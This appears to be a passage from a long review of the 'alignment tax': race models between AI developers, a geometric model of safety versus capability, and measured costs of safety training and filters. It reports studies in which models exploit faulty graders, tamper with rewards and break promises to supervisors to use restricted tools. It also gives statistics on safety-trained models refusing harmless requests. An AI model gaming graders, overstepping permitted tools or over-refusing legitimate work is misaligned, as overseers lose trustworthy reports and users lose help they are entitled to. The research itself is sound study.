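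Gan took the 75 percent risk at full speed and the 18-month full-speed period from a published scenario, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, and then fitted the strength of the contest to match that assumption. The table is more useful for its comparisons than for its forecasts. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the prize accounts for less of the gap. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour.

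Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that a race with more companies is more dangerous. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. When there are few companies, extra resources can make the race safer, so the effect of cheap computing would depend on the number of companies as well as on how the tax grows.

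According to the same article, a company that convincingly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. Rivals also slow down in Gan's model, but their response is weak. One company's restraint achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring.

Rivals may be able to cooperate without a rule if they can watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster is possible only while the leading system is ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, keeping pace with safety knowledge is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

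Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both slow to the pace of safety progress. Both are better off pacing if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year. They may still race even then, because a firm that stops alone can't remove the danger from its rival's system. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, since the firms give up less growth. Better safety research therefore encourages restraint in this model, whereas in the trade-off model it can encourage developers to take more risk. But the firms may still race even when safety progresses almost as fast as their top speed.

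Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a related case where the danger comes only from developing AI further and a firm that stops can't restart. If the risk is high, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, and they trust each other to be rational, they stop in time. If detection is too slow or trust is too low, they may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

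### A tax that rises and falls

The cost of safety may change a great deal as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) measures this "safety tax" as the spending on safety needed to keep risk acceptable, relative to spending on capabilities. The tax should start low, because weak technology does little damage. It will probably peak while safety research still needs funding, then fall once researchers have found the best methods and only the cost of applying them remains.

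Developers need to coordinate well enough to sustain the alignment tax at its peak. Suppose the required tax is 5 percent for early systems, 60 percent for the next generation and 10 percent after that. Developers willing to accept 30 percent throughout would exceed the average of 25 percent but fall short on the second generation. Cotton-Barratt thought a tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to manage, while one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capabilities would need very serious coordination. A sudden or long peak is also harder to handle. Developers could do some of the research in advance, but other work may be impossible until the more capable systems exist.

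Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, guessed that the safety tax will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent power base or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. By the time AI is far cleverer than people, earlier systems may have worked out much of the theory for aligning it. In the period between, AI might automate capability research much faster than safety research, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

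AI could also help companies or governments reach agreements before the peak, which may allow them to accept a higher alignment tax. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommended speeding up such uses of AI and laying the political groundwork early.

Will Aldred, a commenter, doubted that very advanced AI would be as good at philosophy as this picture seems to need, and put the chance that it would be by default at 30 to 40 percent. Cotton-Barratt replied that aligning the next system needs only good reasoning about questions that have factual answers, even if nobody can test those answers yet, and that developers could train this skill on simpler problems with known answers. The reply is plausible, but it is not evidence that the tax will fall, and Cotton-Barratt was not very confident about where the peak lies. Wherever it lies, the tax still has to be compared with the willingness to pay at each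 moment.

### Assumptions behind the results

Most of the race models assume that developers know how much danger they add by cutting safety, but real developers have to guess. The developer with the most optimistic guess will tend to spend the least on safety and may therefore be the most likely to win, so these models could understate the danger. Jensen and colleagues let developers hold different beliefs about the risk, but still assume that each developer knows exactly what its rivals believe.

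The reward for finishing first matters even more. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes one winner and no reward for second place. When Gan made early arrival half as important, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 49 percent, and it fell to 12 percent when early arrival didn't matter at all. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that companies may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. The models therefore give more reason to worry about a race to a decisive advantage than about ordinary markets where customers can switch.

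Results also depend on who is harmed by a disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster hurts every team equally, so much of the harm from a careless winner falls on others. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which also models a race between safe and unsafe developers, the risk falls on the unsafe developer. That assumption fits a product failure that ruins one company better than it fits a loss of control over AI.

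People may not calculate the way these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's previous choice, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A few simple rules of this kind could reproduce the overall pattern. The experiment supports the idea that competition makes people take risks they might otherwise avoid, but its participants were not running AI companies with billions of dollars at stake.

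Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reached the more hopeful result that a country that falls behind is not always the most reckless developer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country is not very capable, the trailing country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Finally, the models usually spread the cost of safety over a developer's whole system. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests using expensive, very safe AI only for the less than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If 1 percent of tasks cost ten times as much and the rest cost the same, total costs rise by 9 percent. At a hundred times the cost, they rise by 99 percent. Competing developers might well accept a 9 percent increase, but only if they can tell beforehand which tasks are dangerous.

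## Whether safety must cost capability

The race models assume, without explaining why, that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. The reason is clear when the safety measure is a filter or an extra month of testing, but it is less obvious why training a model to be safe should make it any worse at mathematics or coding. One possible explanation is that the model stores safety and skill in overlapping form, so training that changes one also disturbs the other.

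### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turns this explanation into geometry. While a language model works on a text, each of its layers represents that text as a long list of numbers. A list of d numbers marks a point in a space with d dimensions, and there is evidence that some concepts, such as refusing a request, correspond to directions in that space. Young assumes that shifting the representation in one direction makes the model safer and that shifting it in another makes it better at some task. The model uses these symbols:

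- v is the safety direction and c is the capability direction, both arrows of length 1.
- α is the angle between v and c.
- δ is the shift that alignment training causes.
- B is the budget, the greatest length δ can have. It stands for the penalty that developers often use in post-training to keep a model close to its earlier self.
- ΔS is the safety gain, or how far δ moves the representation along v.
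- ΔC is the change in capability, or how far δ moves it along c. A negative ΔC is a loss.

The largest safety gain available for each change in capability is then:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The first term is the safety that comes with the change in capability. The second is the safety that the rest of the budget can add through movement perpendicular to c.

If B = 1 and α = 120°, the two directions point partly away from each other. A developer who maximizes safety moves straight along v, gaining 1 in safety and losing 0.5 in capability. Holding capability fixed instead (ΔC = 0) gives a safety gain of sin 120°, or about 0.87, which is only 13 percent less. The developer could also raise both safety and capability by 0.5 by moving in the direction halfway between the two.

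At α = 60°, the directions point partly the same way. The full safety gain of 1 now comes with a capability gain of 0.5, and holding capability fixed would again reduce the safety gain to 0.87. Other angles give these results:

| Angle α | Capability change at full safety gain | Safety gain with capability fixed | Largest equal gain in both | Tax rate τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
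| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is Young's alignment tax rate, τ. For one capability, it equals cos² α. For several, it is the squared length of the projection of v onto the space spanned by their directions. The safety gain available without changing any capability is B√(1 − τ), so a tax rate of 0.25 still leaves 87 percent of the full gain.

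The rate is the same at 60° and 120° because cos α is 0.5 at the first angle and −0.5 at the second, and squaring removes the minus sign. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are connected, but not whether they conflict. Young hopes developers will measure it for each task before training to predict which abilities will suffer, but they would need cos α itself to make that prediction.

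Young's reading of α = 0 has the same problem. Young calls this case "the hard problem", in which every safety gain reduces capability by almost as much. But at α = 0 the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The one-to-one conflict occurs at α = 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young's description would be right if v pointed towards danger, as in the paper's example of a dangerous ability that developers can't remove without removing a useful one. But moving along v would then make the model less safe, which contradicts the definition of ΔS as a gain.

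The tax also depends on the choice of baseline. At 60°, the safest model is better at its task than the original model, so its tax is negative relative to that model. But a developer who cared only about capability could use the whole budget to move along c and gain 1 instead of 0.5, so the safe model still falls short on Christiano's competitiveness test. The safest model is also the most capable one only when α = 0.

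Young also argues that protecting a capability can ease a conflict between two safety goals. Suppose that harmlessness and helpfulness are at right angles, and that better reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless, with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5. If the developer keeps reasoning fixed, the angle between what remains of the two goals narrows to about 71°. This doesn't make larger gains possible, because a restriction can't create new options. The best equal gain in both goals is 0.71 with or without the restriction, which does show that a developer can sometimes protect an ability without giving up any of that gain.

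### The part of the tax that growth could remove

A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features can't all be at right angles to each other. Larger models have more room. Young therefore splits the tax rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

The first part, τ₀, comes from real connections between safety and a capability, and does not change with model size. The second, R(d), comes from crowding. If unrelated features point in random directions, each unrelated capability adds 1/d to the rate on average. A hundred of them would add 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. If τ₀ were 0.25, the total would fall from 0.35 to 0.26 and could never go below 0.25.

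This works only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. A model with ten times as many dimensions and ten times as many unrelated capabilities is as crowded as before. Young also treats representations as random, though real models learn organised ones, and accepts that the exact rate of decline depends on this simplification.

The overlap may be permanent for persuasive writing, because persuading and manipulating readers both require guessing what they believe and which arguments will move them. Advanced chemistry similarly includes much of the knowledge needed to make dangerous compounds. Young suggests measuring each task's tax rate in models of different sizes. If the rate keeps falling as models grow, the overlap was due to crowding, and if it levels off, the connection is real. But τ₀ is a sum of squares, so the rate could also level off for an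 ability that safety training permanently improves.

The theory depends on safety and capability behaving like straight directions, at least for small changes. Large changes could rotate those directions. The theory describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover attackers who search for a prompt that makes a model misbehave, and Young expects safety against them to require a greater loss of capability. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a developer could move a model along a direction that measures polite refusals, lose little capability, and leave more serious faults untouched. Young reports no measurements of the angles, and does not count earlier experiments as evidence, since any theory with an adjustable angle could fit their results.

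### Settings that trade safety for capability

Even if safety training cost nothing, the people who run an AI system would have other decisions to make. Many of these work like a dial with a safer, less capable end and a riskier, more capable one:

- **Testing.** Staff and computing power that test one model can't build the next. Some testing speeds development up because it finds faults that developers would want to fix anyway, but beyond a certain point further testing buys only safety.
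- **Human approval.** A system works faster if it can carry out plans that nobody has checked, including plans that nobody could understand.
- **Access.** Money, extra computers and an open internet connection let a system do more, and also let a misaligned one do more damage before anyone can stop it.
- **Rules.** An AI that keeps to the spirit of every law and custom will pass up some actions that would have worked well.

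An alignment method that removes every such dial is hard to imagine, so having one is a poor reason to reject a method. It matters more how much less effective the AI is at the safe setting. A method is hopeless if an unsafe AI can do things that the safe one can't do with any amount of resources, and the safe one is also too weak to help with alignment research. Otherwise the method may be worth having, and a smaller loss of effectiveness is better.

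How much safety measures reduce capability also depends on how strict they have to be. Suppose that checking one action takes a person as long as the AI needs for 50 actions. If people check one action in a thousand, the work takes 5 percent longer. If they check every action, it takes 51 times as long. Better alignment could make the lighter check sufficient, so the trade-off between safety and speed would remain but matter much less.

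Somebody will always be tempted to choose the riskier setting, such as the owner of a failing company or a parent whose child has an incurable disease. Liability insurance is a weak remedy for catastrophes that nobody knows how to price, or that leave nobody to sue. Governments could require a safe setting, but only if inspectors can see how a developer has set the dial. A dial that inspectors can see may therefore protect people better than one that developers can secretly turn, even if its safe setting sacrifices somewhat more capability. But a large loss of capability would tempt people to evade the law, and they could hide AI research in a basement or a military base.

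Developers who want to be careful also limit how much usefulness they will give up for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common model of this choice, in which a developer picks the safeguards that add the most safety for the usefulness lost, until it reaches its limit. It adds that developers don't necessarily choose this way. If they don't, reducing how much usefulness a safeguard sacrifices may do little to get it adopted.

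### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for alignment methods that also make a model more capable, because companies will keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers want. A careless company has no reason to use an alignment method, even one with no drawbacks, unless it improves the product. The post reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65 percent disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive goals.

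The post's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's ratings. Researchers developed the method partly for alignment, but all the leading companies adopted it, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because it made their models much more useful. Another example is process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. The post credits this method for the improved safety and ability of OpenAI's o1 models, though a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using it.

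The post also expresses hope for AI that considers how its actions affect others, as people do through empathy. Such an AI might be easier to trust and better at working with people. This idea is more speculative, since nobody has yet shown that such a design improves either safety or capability in a powerful system.

One commenter objected that human feedback rewards answers both for being helpful and for being harmless, and that rewarding helpfulness probably accounts for most of the gain in usefulness. If a company told its raters to ignore harmlessness, its model would probably become even more capable, at least to customers who dislike refusals. The same commenter described an AI that thinks through the consequences of each action before taking it. This could make the AI more effective, but checking the ethical consequences as well would take slightly longer than checking only whether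 the action would work.

The authors replied that some methods can serve either purpose, while others inherently improve alignment and capability together, and they put human feedback in the second group. The commenter's objection still seems right for harmlessness training, but the authors have the better argument on instruction-following training. A pretrained model that doesn't follow its user's instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so training it to follow them improves both usefulness and alignment.

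Another commenter distinguished several meanings of the tax. Alignment work could make AI more useful on average, which would be a negative tax, while the easiest dangerous AI to build remained much easier to build than the easiest safe one, which would be a positive tax. The authors accepted this and said they were interested in methods good enough to change which kind of AI companies choose to build. Only the second meaning matters for the competitiveness test.

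A general argument suggests that the tax can't be negative in that sense. A developer who doesn't care about safety can use any technique that a careful developer uses, including those that began as alignment research, and can drop any part that doesn't help. The best unsafe system should therefore be at least as capable as the best safe one. At best, alignment research can bring the tax to zero, and only if the improvement in capability is inseparable from the improvement in safety. But the argument compares the best systems anyone could build, and companies may not find them. A safe method that already works well could produce a more capable system than any unsafe method yet invented, even if a better unsafe method is possible in theory.

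The sharpest disagreement was about whether human feedback improves alignment at all. A critic argued that it teaches models to avoid actions people can recognise as bad, which hides the remaining problems and makes AI more profitable to build. Its defenders replied that it does reduce some dangers, since models without such training would readily explain how to make anthrax or bombs. Both can be right, because training can prevent harms that people recognise while making other misbehaviour harder to see.

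### Unsafe traits from capability training

Much of AI models' recent improvement in coding and reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with automatic graders, programs that score a model's work. As with Christiano's reward button, a model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what developers intended. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The method trains two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward one behaviour while the company's leaders prefer the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. If each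 copy then shows more of the behaviour it was taught graders reward than the other copy does, the model is following the grader rather than its developers.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

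| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be very honest, but only when it thought graders rewarded honesty. On harmless questions of coding style, the model also became more likely on average to side with the grader during training, while its response to other authorities changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tasks.

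Models that had learned to cheat on tests showed more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that the average shift towards the grader's wishes was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to exploit faulty graders. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

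During a training course, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The o3 result also comes from a single training run. Together, the two results suggest that capability training can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

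Faulty graders are one likely cause. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes. In one, the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another, it evaluated its own work. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

Variety in the training tasks may be another. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which two ways of thinking compete, one that considers the reward and one that relies on skills specific to the task. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a model starts out thinking about the grader in 1 percent of its attempts, and because this works better, each round of training multiplies the odds of doing it by 1.2. If ordinary skill catches up after ten rounds, the share stops at about 6 percent. If lessons from other tasks carry over and have the effect of thirty rounds in the same time, the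 share reaches about 71 percent. A way of thinking that helps on every task can therefore become the more common one even if it starts out rare.

The result assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage from the start and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that the two ways of thinking share no skills. A commenter added that learning any skill takes effort, so a model might not learn reward-seeking that worked only on top of ordinary skill. Another noted that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks. Varied training may therefore favour general abilities that developers want as well as the ones they fear.

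Better measurements could settle some of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper tests the framework on several training set-ups and aims to help developers remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms. The research group Geodesic studies models before reinforcement learning, since a trait that is already common at that stage may grow faster than competing traits.

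If reward-seeking comes from the same training that makes models capable, removing it could make them less capable, because developers might have to give up some of that training. But if faulty graders cause it, repairing them could make models both safer and more capable, since training with a coding grader that accepts only working programs also improves a model's programming. The overall alignment tax would then depend on whether building good graders costs more than the added performance is worth.

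Reward-seeking would also make the alignment tax harder to measure. A reward-seeking model that goes through safety training may learn what safety graders reward, do well on safety tests, and keep its other abilities. Its developer would record a small tax for a model that was still not aligned.

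## Measured costs of safety training and safeguards

The most direct way to measure how much safety training reduces a model's performance is to test the model before and after. Researchers have run such comparisons since 2021 and found losses ranging from nothing to about two thirds of a model's reasoning score. The size of the loss depends heavily on the training method.

### Early measurements on language models

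Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first tried to change behaviour without any training. They began every request with a 4,600-word text containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They tested seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. On two tests of Python programming, the text made the smaller models significantly worse, presumably by confusing them, but the two largest noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the text. The format of the questions changed Lambada scores by far more than the text did, so small differences on that test mean little. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment methods might still have a cost.

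OpenAI soon found one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the version that learned from people's ratings. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion weights, when the questions came without worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | After feedback mixed with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
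| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

For the last column, OpenAI's researchers kept training the model on some of GPT-3's original text while it learned from the ratings. This roughly doubled the training time but recovered most of the loss on two tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Some of the remaining loss probably came from a change in how the model answered. The mixed version scored 69.9 on SQuADv2, compared with 69.8 for GPT-3, when each question came with a few worked examples.

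Without the mixing, larger models lost more on SQuADv2. The smallest model's score fell by 6.6 points, that of a model with 6 billion weights by 11.2, and the largest model's by 20.6. The final round of feedback training used only 1.6 percent as much computing as GPT-3's own training. InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and it gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store. These losses therefore came from learning to follow instructions in the way raters liked.

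In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how a model's existing skills changed during training. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to follow instructions, and then trained it on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. As its answers earned higher rewards, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Its common sense improved at first and then declined. Stopping early or penalising large changes to the weights protected the old skills, but the model then learned less from the feedback.

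The best compromise was to average the weights from before and after the feedback training. Lin and colleagues improved this by averaging different layers in different proportions. When they applied the improved method to Zephyr-7B, its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and an AI judge preferred its answers slightly more often. They acknowledged that averaging did not eliminate the tax.

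### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and coding. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of teaching such models to refuse harmful requests. The main model tested, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion weights. Other researchers made it by training a general model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked solutions to difficult problems.

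Huang and colleagues trained copies of s1.1-32B on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, for five passes each. In one set, DirectRefusal, each response is a short, fixed thought and a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, each response is a long chain of reasoning followed by an answer. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science, and had an automatic judge rate their answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

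| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen was before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced the reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Training on eight chips took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain. In Leike's classification, this safety training had a very small development tax but could have a large performance tax.

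SafeChain training had very different effects on two other reasoning models also made from Qwen. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the science test, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO32B lost 8 points on the same test, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses.

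### Safety examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Training makes a model more likely to produce the exact words of its examples. If another model wrote those examples in a very different style, the weights may have to change a great deal, which can disturb other skills. Xie and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words before they trained it. They kept the original text wherever the rewrite ran too long or commented on the task instead of doing it.

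They tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the 2025 experiment, with three sets of safety examples. The responses in STAR-1 contain reasoning about written safety policies, and those in R1-ACT cover the problem, the possible harm and the solution in turn. Before safety training, the model had an average reasoning score of 57.8 and gave harmful answers to 55.1 percent of the BeaverTails test questions.

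| Safety examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Harmful answers, original text | Harmful answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 17.1% | 4.8% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 40.0% | 39.9% |

Rewriting reduced the loss from 39 points to 9 with DirectRefusal, but only from 17 to 14 with STAR-1. It also lowered the DirectRefusal version's share of safe responses to a set of jailbreak prompts from 98.8 to 91.2 percent. When Xie and colleagues increased the proportion of rewritten examples, the model stayed closer to its earlier behaviour and reasoned better, which supports their explanation. They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. The model could apparently still recognise harmful requests and needed little training to refuse them, so much of the damage in these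 experiments may come from training for longer than necessary.

### Rewards that protect reasoning

A model can also learn safety from rewards for its own answers. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three DeepSeek reasoning models this way, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, as well as the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion. The models first had a short round of supervised training on 100 harmful prompts. In the main training, they answered a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. GPT-4o graded each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assessed the danger, whether any part of the response was harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the refusal offered useful advice. On ordinary problems, the models earned rewards for correct answers.

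The method also adjusts the training when safety and reasoning conflict. At each step, the software calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the safety change would make reasoning worse, the software removes the conflicting part:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ·gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²] gᵣ

Here gₛ is the safety change, gᵣ is the reasoning change, and gₛ·gᵣ is negative when they conflict. If gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−0.6, 0.8), then gₛ·gᵣ = −0.6, and the corrected safety change is (0, 0.8). It is 80 percent as long as the original and no longer conflicts with the reasoning change. Sun and colleagues apply this correction at every step, which is the geometric model's option of holding capability fixed. They proved that it removes the tax except for effects that shrink quickly as the steps get smaller. The proof covers only the kinds of reasoning in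 the training mixture, so other skills could still get worse.

| Model | Unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts | Average score in mathematics, coding and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 44.0% → 2.0% | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 46.8% → 1.6% | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion weights | 44.0% → 0% | 73.3 → 73.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers on another test fell from 5.4 to 1.2 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. In September 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* concluded that the remedies available then still left a slight loss of capability. Sun and colleagues came close to removing that loss on average scores, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

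The correction seems to have contributed only a little. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on a mathematics test and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. A version trained with no ordinary problems also scored 90.6 in mathematics, 2 points below the model before this training, whereas s1.1-32B lost 31 points with DirectRefusal. The loss is probably smaller because a model learning from rewards practises on responses it wrote itself, as in the rewriting experiment, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

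### Reasoning training that makes models less safe

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. When researchers trained Qwen to reason, producing s1.1-32B, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 16.7 to 60.4 percent, although nobody had trained it to be harmful. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 18.6 to 55.1 percent. Some of the safety training that Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues measured therefore repaired this damage. A developer who skips the repair keeps the full gain in reasoning, which is the temptation in the race models.

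Forgetting is one possible cause, since the reasoning examples contained little or no practice in refusing. But reasoning before an answer may also be a risk in itself. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, could separate the two by using Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights:

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers without reasoning | Unsafe answers with reasoning |
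|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion weights | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion weights | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model was small enough that it could be due to chance. The increases were larger, between 5 and 13 points, when Latif and colleagues also counted harmful material in the written reasoning. Users of open models can read that reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal. The jump in s1.1-32B is much larger than the effect of switching reasoning on, so most of it probably came from the training.

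Latif and colleagues also tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a small model that rivals much larger ones on reasoning tests. Their method makes 30 copies of the model, each with slight random changes to its weights, and scores the copies' responses to 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. It then moves the original model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting values, which limits the loss of other skills. During training, but not in the final tests, the researchers added an instruction to assess each request for harm.

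Unsafe responses fell from 15.4 to 9.9 percent, close to the 10.5 percent of the model VibeThinker's developers started from. The repaired model solved 185 of 200 mathematics problems, one fewer than before. Without the pull towards the starting values, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8 percent, and the model solved 183 problems. The repair barely lowered the mathematics score, but this result comes from a single training run and a single mathematics test, and the same AI judge scored both the training answers and the final ones.

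### Refusals, filters and readable reasoning

A model can keep its scores in mathematics and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested this with prompts that look dangerous but aren't, of the kind that ask how to kill a frozen computer program. The table shows what happened to the 7-billion model:

| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
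|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| After safety training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| After safety training that also rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

This model's main safety and reasoning scores match those of the version that refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Those scores alone would suggest that safety training had lowered performance by less than a point. The extra training halved the refusals of harmless prompts, but the model still refused nearly five times as many as it had at the start. The model trained with SafeChain refused only 2 percent of the harmless prompts but responded safely to just 59 percent of the harmful ones.

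These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. If one request in a hundred looked like them, the first version of the safety training would add 0.43 refusals per hundred requests and the second 0.18. The added refusals would hardly matter to a student asking about history, but a nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer testing a company's security might encounter them often.

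Safeguards outside the model add to running costs. Askell and colleagues put a long text before each request, which took up computing and memory. They then trained the model to respond as if the text were there, so that it no longer had to be included. People who compared the two versions preferred the one with the text 53 percent of the time.

Filters now need much less computing and refuse fewer ordinary requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check requests and answers for help with the most dangerous tasks, such as making chemical weapons. In 2025, Anthropic reported that they added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run a model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 successor runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. It added about 1 percent to the computing and refused about 0.05 percent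 of ordinary traffic. At a billion requests a day, the earlier system would add 3.8 million refusals and the later one about 500,000. These filters cover a narrow range of subjects, and broader ones could need more computing or refuse more ordinary requests.

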